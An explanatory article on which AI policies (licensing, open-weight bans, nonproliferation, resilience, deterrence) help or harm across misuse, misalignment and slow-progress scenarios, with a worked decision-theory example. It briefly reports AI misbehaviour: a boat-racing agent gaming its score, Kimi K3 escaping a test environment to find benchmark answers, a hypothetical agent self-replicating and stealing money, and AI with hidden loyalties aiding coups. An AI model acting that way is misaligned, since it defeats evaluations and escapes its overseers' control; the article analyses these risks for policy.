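# AI policies that hold up across different scenarios of misuse and misalignment

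## What makes an AI policy depend on a scenario?

AI policy is the set of laws, standards, public spending and international agreements that governments use to try to benefit from artificial intelligence (AI) and limit its harms. Proposals range from reporting duties for developers to a permanent ban on the most capable systems. Most of them depend on assumptions about the future, which their sponsors do not always state. For example, someone who wants to restrict who may train large AI models usually has in mind a particular danger, such as criminals obtaining a model or a system that its own makers cannot control, and a rough idea of when it will arrive. If those assumptions are wrong, the restriction may achieve nothing or make a different danger worse. Researchers disagree deeply about these assumptions, so a government that waits for them to agree may wait a long time.

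### Kinds of harm

Much of the debate concerns two dangers, misuse and misalignment. Misuse is harm done by people who use AI for harmful ends. They may be numerous minor actors, such as fraud rings, or a few powerful ones, such as a government that turns AI against its own citizens. *AI as Normal Technology* (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, uses phishing as an example. An attacker scans social media profiles, picks out employees who have posted personal details, has a model write each of them a tailored message, and then exploits the accounts of those who give up their passwords. Writing a persuasive email is not malicious in itself, and nothing in the request shows whether the email is for marketing or theft.

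Unlike misuse, misalignment doesn't require anyone to intend harm. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. Narayanan and Kapoor mention an agent that learned to play a boat-racing game. It scored points by hitting targets, so it kept circling one area to hit the same ones and never went on to the finish line. People who worry about misalignment fear the same mismatch in a far more capable system with far more access to the world. Narayanan and Kapoor, however, expect agents built like the boat-racing one to be more useless than dangerous in open-ended settings.

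Some harms come from neither misuse nor misalignment. When Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), analysts mostly sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents. Accidents meant harm from systems that behave in unintended ways, which can include misalignment. (Narayanan and Kapoor define misalignment more narrowly, as a system working as designed or commanded when the design or command is at fault.) Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structural risk, where a technology changes the incentives around it so that competent, well-meaning people make dangerous choices. Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent reading, its interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, which helped bring on the war even though no trains malfunctioned.

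Their other case shows how easily an observer can mistake the cause of a harm. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a person, and commentators blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because an over-sensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. The engineers were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Better engineers might have helped a little, but rules that changed the incentives would have helped more.

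Even with structural risk added, the borders between categories stay blurred. A commenter on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" means existential risk) points to harms that are negligent but unintended, which fall between accident and misuse. An example would be harm from a system that a company released despite having good reason to distrust it. The label matters for policy because the remedy depends on it. Restricting access makes sense against a malicious user but does nothing about a careless developer who already has a licence.

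### From scenarios to policies

A scenario is an internally consistent account of how AI might develop and affect society. Planners use scenarios to prepare for a future rather than to predict it, partly because attempts to predict AI have gone badly. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* points out that AI experts give very different answers to the same survey question, that their answers shift with its wording, and that forecasters lack the set of similar past events they would usually use to estimate a base rate.

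However, the scenarios a person takes seriously depend on their worldview, a bundle of assumptions about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor say this bundle also includes a vocabulary, ways of interpreting evidence and possibly values, all of which reinforce one another. For example, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, which sounds like the fastest adoption of a technology in living memory. But most of them used it rarely, so it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. People who expect rapid upheaval can correctly cite the adoption rate, while those who expect AI to spread slowly can correctly cite the share of working hours.

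Now take a law that forbids anyone to train a large AI model without a licence. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests government pre-approvals based on compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model. In September 2026 two American legislators, Sanders and Casar, proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It would prohibit superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, though the bill defines it more widely) and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules and a process for reviewing models. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reads the bill as a permit system, with the new department free to decide what counts as "advanced". When the sponsors unveiled the bill, Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen.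 Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats have since won a majority, but Wilkins notes that the party's moderates may not back it.

Suppose that such a licence works as intended and that three companies obtain one. If the main danger is a system that escapes human control, three is a good number. Inspectors can watch three companies closely, and every further developer would be another chance of a disastrous mistake. Suppose instead that the systems do what their owners tell them, and that the danger lies in the owners. Then the law has given three companies a technology that nobody else may build, and has removed the rivals who might have kept them in check. The text of the law is identical in both cases. What has changed is an assumption about where harm comes from, and the verdict on the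 law changes with it. (Narayanan and Kapoor class licences as nonproliferation, the attempt to limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI, and they oppose it to resilience, society's capacity to absorb harm and recover.)

If *V*(*x*, *s*) is how well things go in scenario *s* when a government adopts policy *x*, and *V*(0, *s*) is how well they go when it does nothing, then the policy's effect in that scenario is *D*(*s*) = *V*(*x*, *s*) − *V*(0, *s*). A policy is scenario-dependent if *D* is positive in some scenarios and negative in others. A policy is robust if *D* stays at zero or above even when the main assumptions behind the policy prove wrong. People disagree about *V* because they value outcomes differently. For example, some consider human extinction unfathomably bad because it also rules out every future life, while others do not reason this way.

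The question is whether any AI policy does more good than harm without depending on one particular scenario. The economist Robin Hanson looks for one in *Foom Liability*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. ("Foom" is a nickname for an AI system that improves itself with explosive speed.) Hanson worries less than some about near-term catastrophe, but he dislikes any policy that depends on a risk estimate, including his own. He wants measures that bring large benefits if the risk is high and do little harm if it is low. This standard is looser than Narayanan and Kapoor's, which requires a policy to stay helpful, or at least harmless, when its assumptions fail. Hanson would accept a small loss in the mild case for a large gain in the dangerous one, much as a householder accepts an insurance premium. People applying his standard would then have to argue about whether the loss really is small.

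### Two worldviews

*AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, has done more than any other scenario to make rapid progress concrete. They aimed for predictive accuracy, so it is also a forecast, though they describe it as one of many possible futures. In the scenario, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. By early 2026 its models make its algorithmic progress 50% faster, and by January 2027 they triple its pace. As one co-author summarised the next steps to Lawfare, coding agents surpass every human coder in early 2027, and AI research is fully automated by the middle of the year. By the end of 2027 AI surpasses all humans at all tasks, although Kokotajlo and colleagues think this last stretch could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster. The story then splits into two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". According to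 Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, misaligned AI could move against humans as early as 2030, and if alignment succeeds, power by default ends up with a few dozen technology executives and members of the US executive branch.

Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology" is the usual opposing view. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal but did so slowly. They separate progress in AI methods from the building of applications and from adoption, and argue that each moves at its own speed, with the later stages delaying AI's effects. Electric dynamos took nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners had to redesign the layout of their plants before they gained much. Where errors can do serious harm, caution slows adoption further. The health-software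 company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect large economic and social effects to take decades, and people to keep control of AI as they do of other tools. They consider catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show it to be zero. They expect harms like those of earlier technologies under capitalism, such as inequality and concentrated power.

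The essay dates from April 2025, and AI capabilities have since advanced considerably. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated its view that November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which also announced a new research organisation. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still hold that human and organisational change sets the pace of its effects. They see institutions as a source of stability that needs serious reform, and alignment as only one of many defences, of which resilience is the most neglected. They chart responses to AI by how seriously people take its potential and how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a capable model and a changed society. Many AI chief executives score high on the first and low on the second. So do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who concentrate on slowing capabilities,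 which surprised Kapoor and colleagues. Defenders of existing professions and procedures have the opposite profile. Kapoor and colleagues want to score high on both. For example, if clinical trials delay new drugs, they would next ask how to make trials faster and more efficient.

The restatement narrows the disagreement without ending it. The 2025 essay rejected "fast takeoff" and saw no need to plan for it, whereas Kapoor and colleagues now intend to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research, for early warning. Authors from both camps have also written a joint essay on their common ground. Yet on November 10, the day the restatement appeared, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, including several *AI 2027* authors, published their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), which said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive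 in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. Their main evidence was an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly thanks to AI. Kapoor and colleagues pointed to a different test, in which expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents had produced on open-ended questions. Both findings can be true, because a model may speed up human researchers considerably and still fail to do the whole job alone, but it is unclear how long that gap will last.

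### Three things a policy can depend on

The assumptions within each of the two worldviews can vary independently. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, recommends testing a policy by asking "what if?" questions about a detailed scenario. Its examples ask what happens if alignment is much harder than expected, if the head of the company secretly wants to be a dictator, or if progress is slower and China has time to build its own chip industry. These questions concern the source of harm, who holds the technology, and the speed of progress.

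What a policy has to act on depends on where the harm comes from. A law requiring developers to train their models more carefully would address misalignment at its source. It would do little against phishing if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a model writing emails lacks the context to recognise a crime. They would put the effort into email filters, safer browsers and staff training instead.

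Whether a policy arrives in time depends on how fast AI develops, and estimates of that speed have moved in both directions. The Irish Examiner, in *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, reported that the *AI 2027* forecast had moved back to the early 2030s for autonomous coding and to 2034 for superintelligence. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the November update went further still. A regulator that needs three years to hire staff and write rules could be ready under the 2034 forecast but would be too late under the 2027 one. A pause on development works poorly if the danger is decades away, because people forgo the benefits for years and gain little safety. The speed of capabilities also needs to be considered separately from the speed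 of their effects, because Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to advance quickly but their effects to follow at a limited speed.

How widely powerful AI is held depends partly on policy and partly on circumstances that policymakers don't control. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models has already spread, so requiring a licence would restrain law-abiding developers but not malicious ones. Where only a few companies can build such models, a licence requirement does restrain them, but it also keeps the technology concentrated in their hands. *AI 2027* shows that the value of this concentration can change even within a single scenario. Having only a few, closely watched developers is a protection while nobody knows how to align a superintelligent system, but becomes the danger once the developers work out how. The team's later scenario, *AI 2040*,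 which is a recommendation and not a forecast, tries to address both misalignment and concentration. The United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, and, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the extra years are used both to solve alignment and to spread the technology's power widely.

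## Which policies reduce one danger and increase another?

Many measures besides the training licence can help in one scenario and do harm in another. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that defences against one set of AI risks can make another set worse. If the danger is a superintelligence that nobody can control, humanity has to act together, which in practice means a central authority with power over who builds AI. If the danger is people who use AI for their own ends, defence has to be decentralised. Terrorists, fraudsters and exploitative companies act in many places, and so do the people who can stop them, such as a bank's security staff or the volunteers who maintain a piece of software. These defenders need capable AI of their own, and citizens need some assurance that no single group controls it. Meeting both needs usually means making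 powerful AI more widely available, which leaves the central authority with more systems to watch.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a compromise would work. If a government licensed ten developers instead of three, for example, inspectors would find it harder to watch each one closely, and everyone else would still depend on a small group.

The same conflict can arise within a single product. To help a model tell phishing from marketing, its developer could let it read the user's search history. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this violates the basic security rule that a program should have access only to what it needs, and creates a new way to steal personal data. It also gives the model more information and discretion, which may be acceptable if the model is a reliable tool. If the model is misaligned, however, the developer has reduced misuse but made the model more capable of causing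 harm itself.

### The case against nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor reject nonproliferation with few exceptions, partly because they think nobody can enforce it. Many organisations publish their complete code, data and training methods, and states and rich companies can easily afford to train a leading model. Better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost for everyone else. A regulator that watches large data centres today would therefore need increasingly intrusive powers to watch smaller and smaller ones, and other countries would have to do the same.

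Even an enforceable nonproliferation regime would create single points of failure. In the 2000s, malicious programs known as worms targeted Microsoft Windows, and one flaw was enough to expose a vast number of machines. Similarly, if thousands of applications run on the same few AI models, a flaw in one model exposes every application built on it. Nonproliferation also has severe consequences when it fails. If a country relies on keeping AI away from attackers and neglects its defences for years, it will be poorly prepared for capable attackers once someone steals a leading model's weights (its trained parameters).

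Narayanan and Kapoor consider market concentration the most important drawback, given the kind of harm they expect from AI. They also mention a drawback that should worry people who fear misalignment. If only a few companies can build leading models, only those companies' researchers have the deep access that safety research needs.

They propose resilience instead, and argue that most resilience measures would help whatever AI turns out to be. The exceptions are open releases, competition, wide access to AI for defenders, and oversight by several regulators rather than one, which they concede could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend pursuing these measures cautiously for now and staying ready to change course. This part of their programme is therefore not robust by their own definition. It is a gamble that will seem reasonable to someone who shares their expectations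 about AI, and a licensing regime is a similar gamble on the opposite expectations.

### The case for nonproliferation

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare advanced AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technology. Their rule is that a technology with both civilian and military uses should spread widely if it helps defenders more than attackers, but not if it helps attackers more and the attacks could be catastrophic.

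They think AI often falls on the wrong side of this line. An engineered pathogen copies itself while scientists look for a cure, and many viruses have no cure. Operators of power grids and water systems have to close every software flaw, because an attacker needs only one. But they leave known flaws open for years or even decades, a problem called "patch lag." Some can't interrupt the system to install a repair, some depend on old software for compatibility, and some use software whose developer has gone out of business.

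Narayanan and Kapoor reach the opposite conclusion about software. They point out that defenders can use AI to find and repair flaws in their own systems before anyone exploits them. Google, for example, has found more potential security problems in open-source software by adding language models to its testing tools. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Hendrycks and colleagues accept that frequently updated software such as the Chrome browser can be more resilient. A policy that protects people with up-to-date browsers may leave a water company exposed, so policymakers have to judge the balance between offence and defence sector by sector.

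Under nonproliferation, as Hendrycks and colleagues conceive it, governments track advanced chips, developers guard their model weights, and safeguards in the models block malicious requests. They would apply it to "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. They also fear that a single person could deliberately release a capable AI agent without safeguards, which might then copy itself across data centres and steal money to finance its own projects. Nonproliferation makes this less likely by limiting how many people have access to such an agent.

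Enforcement is still a problem. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that ideas and data are hard to control, but chips are physical objects and only a few companies can make the best ones. Chip controls can therefore limit who trains the most capable models even if the knowledge has already spread, at least while those models need enormous numbers of chips. The controls don't help once somebody has trained such a model and published it.

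### What open release changes

Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so defenders can use AI on their own machines to inspect their own software. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, believes that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. The critic Papadatos finds this overstated, because a hospital cannot change its tactics within a week as a ransomware gang can.

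Attackers get the same model without supervision. In July 2026, the British and American governments' AI testing institutes jointly assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight model by the Beijing company Moonshot AI. According to The Decoder, the model helped without any resistance to develop exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) and carry out offensive operations. On a test built from 41 flaws in Chrome's code, it scored far below the leading American models but above every earlier open-weight model. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can remove the guardrails from an open-weight model, so better safeguards would have given only limited protection.

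Open release also weakens the largest companies' hold on AI. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that the best open-weight model trailed the closed leader by three points on a common index and cost 60% as much. Its examples include a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal. Mozilla has long campaigned for open technology, but the price difference is easy to check. Open weights do not guarantee open competition, however. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3's licence requires certain businesses that sell access to the model to make a separate agreement with Moonshot.

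The hardest problem is recalling a model after its weights are published. A company that discovers a model is misaligned can correct it or switch it off on its own servers, but not on other people's machines. In August 2026, Kimi K3 drew attention for escaping from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Moonshot had planned to publish the weights by July 27. Cheating on a benchmark is a minor offence, but Moonshot would have been just as unable to recall the weights if a more dangerous habit had been discovered at that point.

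Outsiders can study an open-weight model for signs of misalignment without permission, which is one reason Narayanan and Kapoor give for favouring open models. They add that closed models make it easier to monitor users. Open release may help researchers discover a misaligned model, but it may also prevent anyone from withdrawing it. Whether the benefit outweighs the risk depends on how much damage the model could do before people find the fault.

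### How far behind are the open models?

How much a ban on open release could achieve depends on the gap between open and closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the open-weight model's score. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November, and it grows daily until a better open model appears. Several earlier flagship open-weight models were two to six months behind at launch.

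Other estimates of the lag are similar for general ability and somewhat longer for hacking. The research group Epoch AI puts the average general lag since January 2026 at four months. It also published Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a lag of four to seven months for the best open-weight model it had tested by the summer, down from six to ten months in earlier evaluations. All of these estimates compare models that the public can use, and laboratories may have had better ones in private for some time.

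The lag between closed and open models gives defenders a head start. Suppose a closed model becomes able to find a kind of software flaw, and an open model can do the same after a time *L*. A defender who has access to the closed model and needs a time *T* to repair its systems is exposed to attackers using the open model for *T* − *L*, or not at all if *T* is shorter than *L*. If the lag is three months, a browser maker that issues repairs within weeks is safe from these attackers, but a hospital that needs a year is exposed for nine months. This estimate is optimistic because some attackers will also misuse closed models. The hospital's exposure could be reduced by banning open release, which would lengthen *L*, or by helping the hospital make repairs, which would shorten *T*. But the hospital gets no head start if the closed model's owner does not let it use the model.

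A ban by one country would do little for *L*. The best American open-weight model on December 3 was Amazon Ergo, which Raschka placed 177 days behind the closed frontier, about three months further back than Kimi. If the United States had banned open release, attackers would have lost Ergo but kept the more capable Chinese model. The ban would have burdened American developers and their customers while barely limiting attackers. Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla. A joint ban with China would do more, and China has its own concerns about proliferation. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reported that Beijing proposed in October to forbid exports of technology that generates malicious software with AI, and to restrict exports of AI tools that help find software flaws, which foreign defenders also use.

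### Moonshot's attempt at a middle way

When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro that October, it tried to keep the benefits of openness while removing some of the danger. It removed cyberattack material from the training data and from the simulated tasks on which the model practised, but kept general coding. Moonshot then compared the model with a similar version trained without these removals, using an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. Constantin reports that the released model solved 81% of the tasks and the other version 90.5%. The predecessor, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

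The treatment doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but about five sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3 remained. This is probably because hacking draws on the same skills as programming, so training a model to understand and repair code also teaches it much of what it needs to break code. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model received far more training than Kimi K3, across hundreds of subject areas, and scored within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on coding. Moonshot might have had to give up much of what makes the model worth downloading to remove most of its hacking ability.

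Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as Baptista quotes the company. By that standard it succeeded, because closed models remained ahead and a rival open-weight model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on the same test. An attacker who wanted the best free hacking tool had no reason to choose Kimi. But this standard is weak because the frontier moves. If every developer promises only to stay below the best existing model, open models can become steadily more dangerous without anyone breaking the promise.

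Defenders also lose something, because the skill that Moonshot's engineers tried to reduce is useful for securing neglected older software, which Moonshot argues open-weight models help organisations to do. Narayanan and Kapoor class the removal of such skills as nonproliferation, and warn that determined adversaries will train their own tools while defenders go without. Anyone with suitable data could also try to train the missing skills back into Kimi. Still, unlike most of the disputed measures, the reduction helps a little against both misuse and misalignment, because a model that is worse at hacking is less dangerous whether a criminal is directing it or it is acting on aims of its own.

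### Many hands or few

Although some kinds of misuse call for wide access to AI, bioterrorism calls for control, as misalignment does. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Hendrycks and colleagues stress how little expertise the cult had, and fear that AI could guide a similar group through designing and spreading a pathogen. This danger doesn't require a misaligned system, and it is one of their main reasons for nonproliferation.

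Narayanan and Kapoor agree that the risk of bioweapons is real but deny that it is specific to AI, since information about them is already widely available online. They would restrict dangerous materials and equipment, which stops a terrorist wherever the instructions came from. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, answers that leading models already give meaningful help to people who want to make pathogens, and that a world in which anyone with a computer can engineer a weapon of mass destruction is not normal. The main question is whether attackers are held back more by a lack of knowledge or a lack of materials. AI changes little if they mainly lack materials, and the money should then go to existing controls. But if they mainly lack knowledge, each widely available model removes part of that obstacle, and no later policy can restore it.

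The blogger oliviahelens thinks Narayanan and Kapoor may still be right about resilience and decentralisation, but for nearly the opposite reason. In the blogger's view, AI is so powerful that the West cannot safely slow its defences while adversaries improve their attacks. People with opposite worldviews can therefore support the same policy, even when people who worry about the same kind of harm disagree about it.

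*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, examines how powerful people could misuse AI to take power. Anyone who wants to seize a country today needs soldiers, officials and technicians, who can refuse. AI systems that do the same work could remove that check. The report describes how this might happen. A head of state or a company chief could replace staff with AI systems loyal to one person. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into systems that the army later adopts. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion and cyberattack.

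Nonproliferation makes an AI-enabled coup easier because it keeps the best systems in a few hands. Alignment offers no protection if it means only that a system does what its owner wants, since a coup leader would want an obedient system. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, that outside experts check the systems for hidden loyalties, and that several independent parties share access to the most powerful capabilities. Sharing access is hard to reconcile with keeping those capabilities as scarce as possible, though limiting access to several trusted institutions is still far more restrictive than opening it to everyone with an internet connection.

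Proposals to merge the leading companies' work into one government-led project take centralisation furthest. Hadshar and Davidson assess the idea in another Forethought essay, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) A merger would end the race between Western companies, but it might also spur China to go faster. A government could protect one project better than several, but that project would be a more attractive target for spies. Hadshar and Davidson are unsure whether a merger would reduce racing or improve security overall. They are more confident that it would concentrate power, because the project would have no domestic rivals, so they tentatively oppose a merger.

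Hendrycks and colleagues also oppose a single American project, although they are among the best-known advocates of nonproliferation. They too fear that whoever has sole possession of superintelligence could set up an unshakable totalitarian regime. They add that China would see such a project by satellite and try to sabotage it before it finished, because China's survival would be at stake whether the project succeeded or lost control of its AI. They want to turn this threat of sabotage into a system of deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Each great power would know that a bid for dominance would provoke a response, beginning with espionage and covert sabotage and rising through open cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They would use this deterrence to preserve a balance among states, and nonproliferation to keep AI from terrorists.

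The case for that arrangement also depends on the scenario. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, a state could enforce the deterrent only by threatening to fire missiles at data centres, which would risk nuclear escalation. Someone who expects a rival's project to produce superintelligence might accept that risk. But if AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, no project offers a decisive advantage, and governments would be risking war over a commercial technology. A balance between states also doesn't protect citizens from their own government using AI against them.

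Restricting AI makes most sense where one more user or one uncontrolled system could cause a catastrophe that nobody can contain. It does harm where defenders need the same technology, or where the people who already have it are the threat. Each of the following policies helps under one assumption and does harm under another.

| Policy | Helps if | Does harm if | Assumption that flips it |
|---|---|---|---|
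| Licences that limit who may train large models | An uncontrollable system is the main danger, and inspectors can watch the few licence holders | The licence holders abuse a technology that nobody else may build | Whether the danger lies in the system or in its owners |
| A ban on open-weight release | One malicious user could cause a catastrophe, or a developer needs to withdraw a misaligned model | Defenders depend on open models, or foreign open models remain available to attackers | Whether attackers or defenders gain more from access, and whether other countries join |
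| Wide access to the most capable models for defenders | Defenders repair their systems faster than attackers adapt | The models are misaligned, and thousands of organisations have installed them | Whether the models reliably do what their users intend |
| Removing hacking skills from a model | Attackers have no equally good alternative | Attackers switch to another model, and defenders lose a tool | Whether attackers can get the same skills elsewhere |
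| Letting a model read more of its users' data to detect misuse | The model is reliable and recognises criminals | The model is misaligned, or thieves obtain the data | Whether people can trust the model with more access |
| One government-led AI project | Competition between companies is what makes developers careless | The project's leaders seize power, or a rival state attacks it | Whether anyone outside the project can hold its leaders to account |
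| Deterrence through threats of sabotage | A rival is close to a superintelligence that would give it dominance | No project is close, and an attack starts a wider conflict | Whether one project can gain a decisive lead |

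## How can policies be compared when nobody agrees on the probabilities?

A government choosing between restricting AI and spreading it has no agreed estimate of how likely each scenario is. Decision theorists call this deep uncertainty, meaning that the parties cannot agree on the probabilities, on how the system works, or on how to value the outcomes. Theorists have proposed several rules for choosing under these conditions, but two governments with the same information can reach different policies by following different rules.

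### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a government considers three scenarios: widespread misuse is the main danger, a misaligned system takes off (improves so fast that people lose control of it), or progress is slow. The government can restrict access to powerful AI, spread access, adopt "common measures", or do nothing. Common measures are policies that people with opposed worldviews might all accept, such as incident reports and better defences. Each entry is *D*(*x*, *s*), the effect of policy *x* in scenario *s* compared with inaction.

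| Policy | Widespread misuse | Misaligned takeoff | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict access | −3 | +10 | −4 |
| Spread access | +8 | −6 | +3 |
| Common measures | +3 | +3 | +1 |
| Inaction | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Checking whether one policy dominates another requires no probabilities. A policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every scenario and better in at least one. Common measures dominate inaction, because *D* is above zero in all three columns. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) write in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that almost all researchers agree a decision maker should discard dominated options, which rules out inaction. Dominance can't rank restricting access, spreading access and common measures against each other, because which of them does better depends on the scenario.

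Policy analysts often call a policy "no-regret" if it beats inaction in every scenario considered. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor apply the label to most of their resilience measures. The name is slightly misleading, because in decision theory regret compares a policy with the best one available, not with doing nothing. If takeoff comes, a government that chose common measures will have gained 3 points when it could have gained 10 by restricting access, and it may regret that a great deal.

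### Expected value

With probabilities in hand, the government could weight each effect by its probability and add up the results. The expected value of policy *x* is

*E*(*x*) = Σ *p*(*s*) × *D*(*x*, *s*),

where Σ stands for the sum over all scenarios. Let *p* be the probability of takeoff, and suppose the other two scenarios are equally likely, so that each has a probability of (1 − *p*)/2. Restricting access is then worth 10*p* − 7(1 − *p*)/2, or 13.5*p* − 3.5. Spreading access is worth 5.5 − 11.5*p*, and common measures are worth 2 + *p*.

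Spreading access has the highest expected value if *p* is below 0.28, and restricting access does if *p* is above 0.44. Common measures are best only between those values, and they lead by at most one point, at 0.36. This range assumes that the other two scenarios are equally likely. It becomes 0.36 to 0.46 if slow progress is impossible, and 0.18 to 0.42 if widespread misuse is impossible.

So the government only needs to know whether the probability of takeoff is above or below a threshold, not its exact value. Advisers who estimate it at 1% and 25% should both recommend spreading access despite their large disagreement, while an adviser who estimates it at 30% should recommend a different policy, even though that estimate is close to 25%.

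### The dispute over risk probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't use probability estimates for the gravest AI risks. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents of similar drivers. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate to large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor say that people forecasting human extinction from AI have no such record and no tested theory, so they rely on personal judgement.

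Estimates of AI risk vary widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people trained in forecasting, spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The 75th-percentile estimate among AI experts (12%) was at least a hundred times higher than the 25th-percentile estimate among superforecasters. The tournament took place before most of the recent progress in AI, and a new one might well produce different numbers, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out.

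A government also can't simply trust the forecasters with the best record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who also knows it but never gives a probability below 1%. The second would overstate the probability of every very rare danger, perhaps by a factor of 10,000. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better.

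An error of this size matters because the stakes multiply it. A 1% chance of losing a billion lives means 10 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% chance means 100,000. If someone also gives extinction an almost infinite negative value, even a tiny probability of it outweighs everything else a government does. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of an eternity in hell makes it rational to believe in God. They also object that a state that forbids open release takes something from people who benefit from it, so it owes them a justification that reasonable people could accept, and a forecaster's hunch doesn't meet that standard.

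In *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replied that everybody makes forecasts, including the critics. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI would probably raise the risk of extinction, which invites the question of how much. They recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates, and the product manager asks which range. Numbers at least make such beliefs precise enough to check. In the weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, commentators published contradictory articles about whether it would, while the Metaculus community's estimate rose from 34% in mid-December to 45% in late January and 70% about two weeks before the invasion.

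The Ukraine example shows that forecasts can be useful, but not that this one is. Wars have precedents, the question had an answer within months, and Narayanan and Kapoor already accept forecasts of geopolitical events and AI milestones. The point about implicit forecasts is harder to rebut. A government that spreads access in the worked example is acting as if the probability of takeoff were below 0.28, even if no official has estimated it.

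But the implied number may have no evidence behind it. A minister who learns that a licensing law makes sense only if *p* exceeds 0.44 still has to persuade people who doubt that it does. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of persuasion on those who want restrictions, and prefer policies that are helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. A reader commenting on their essay asked whether the policies should also be helpful if the risk is high. It seems they should, since uncertainty about a risk is as much a reason to doubt that it is tiny as to doubt that it is large.

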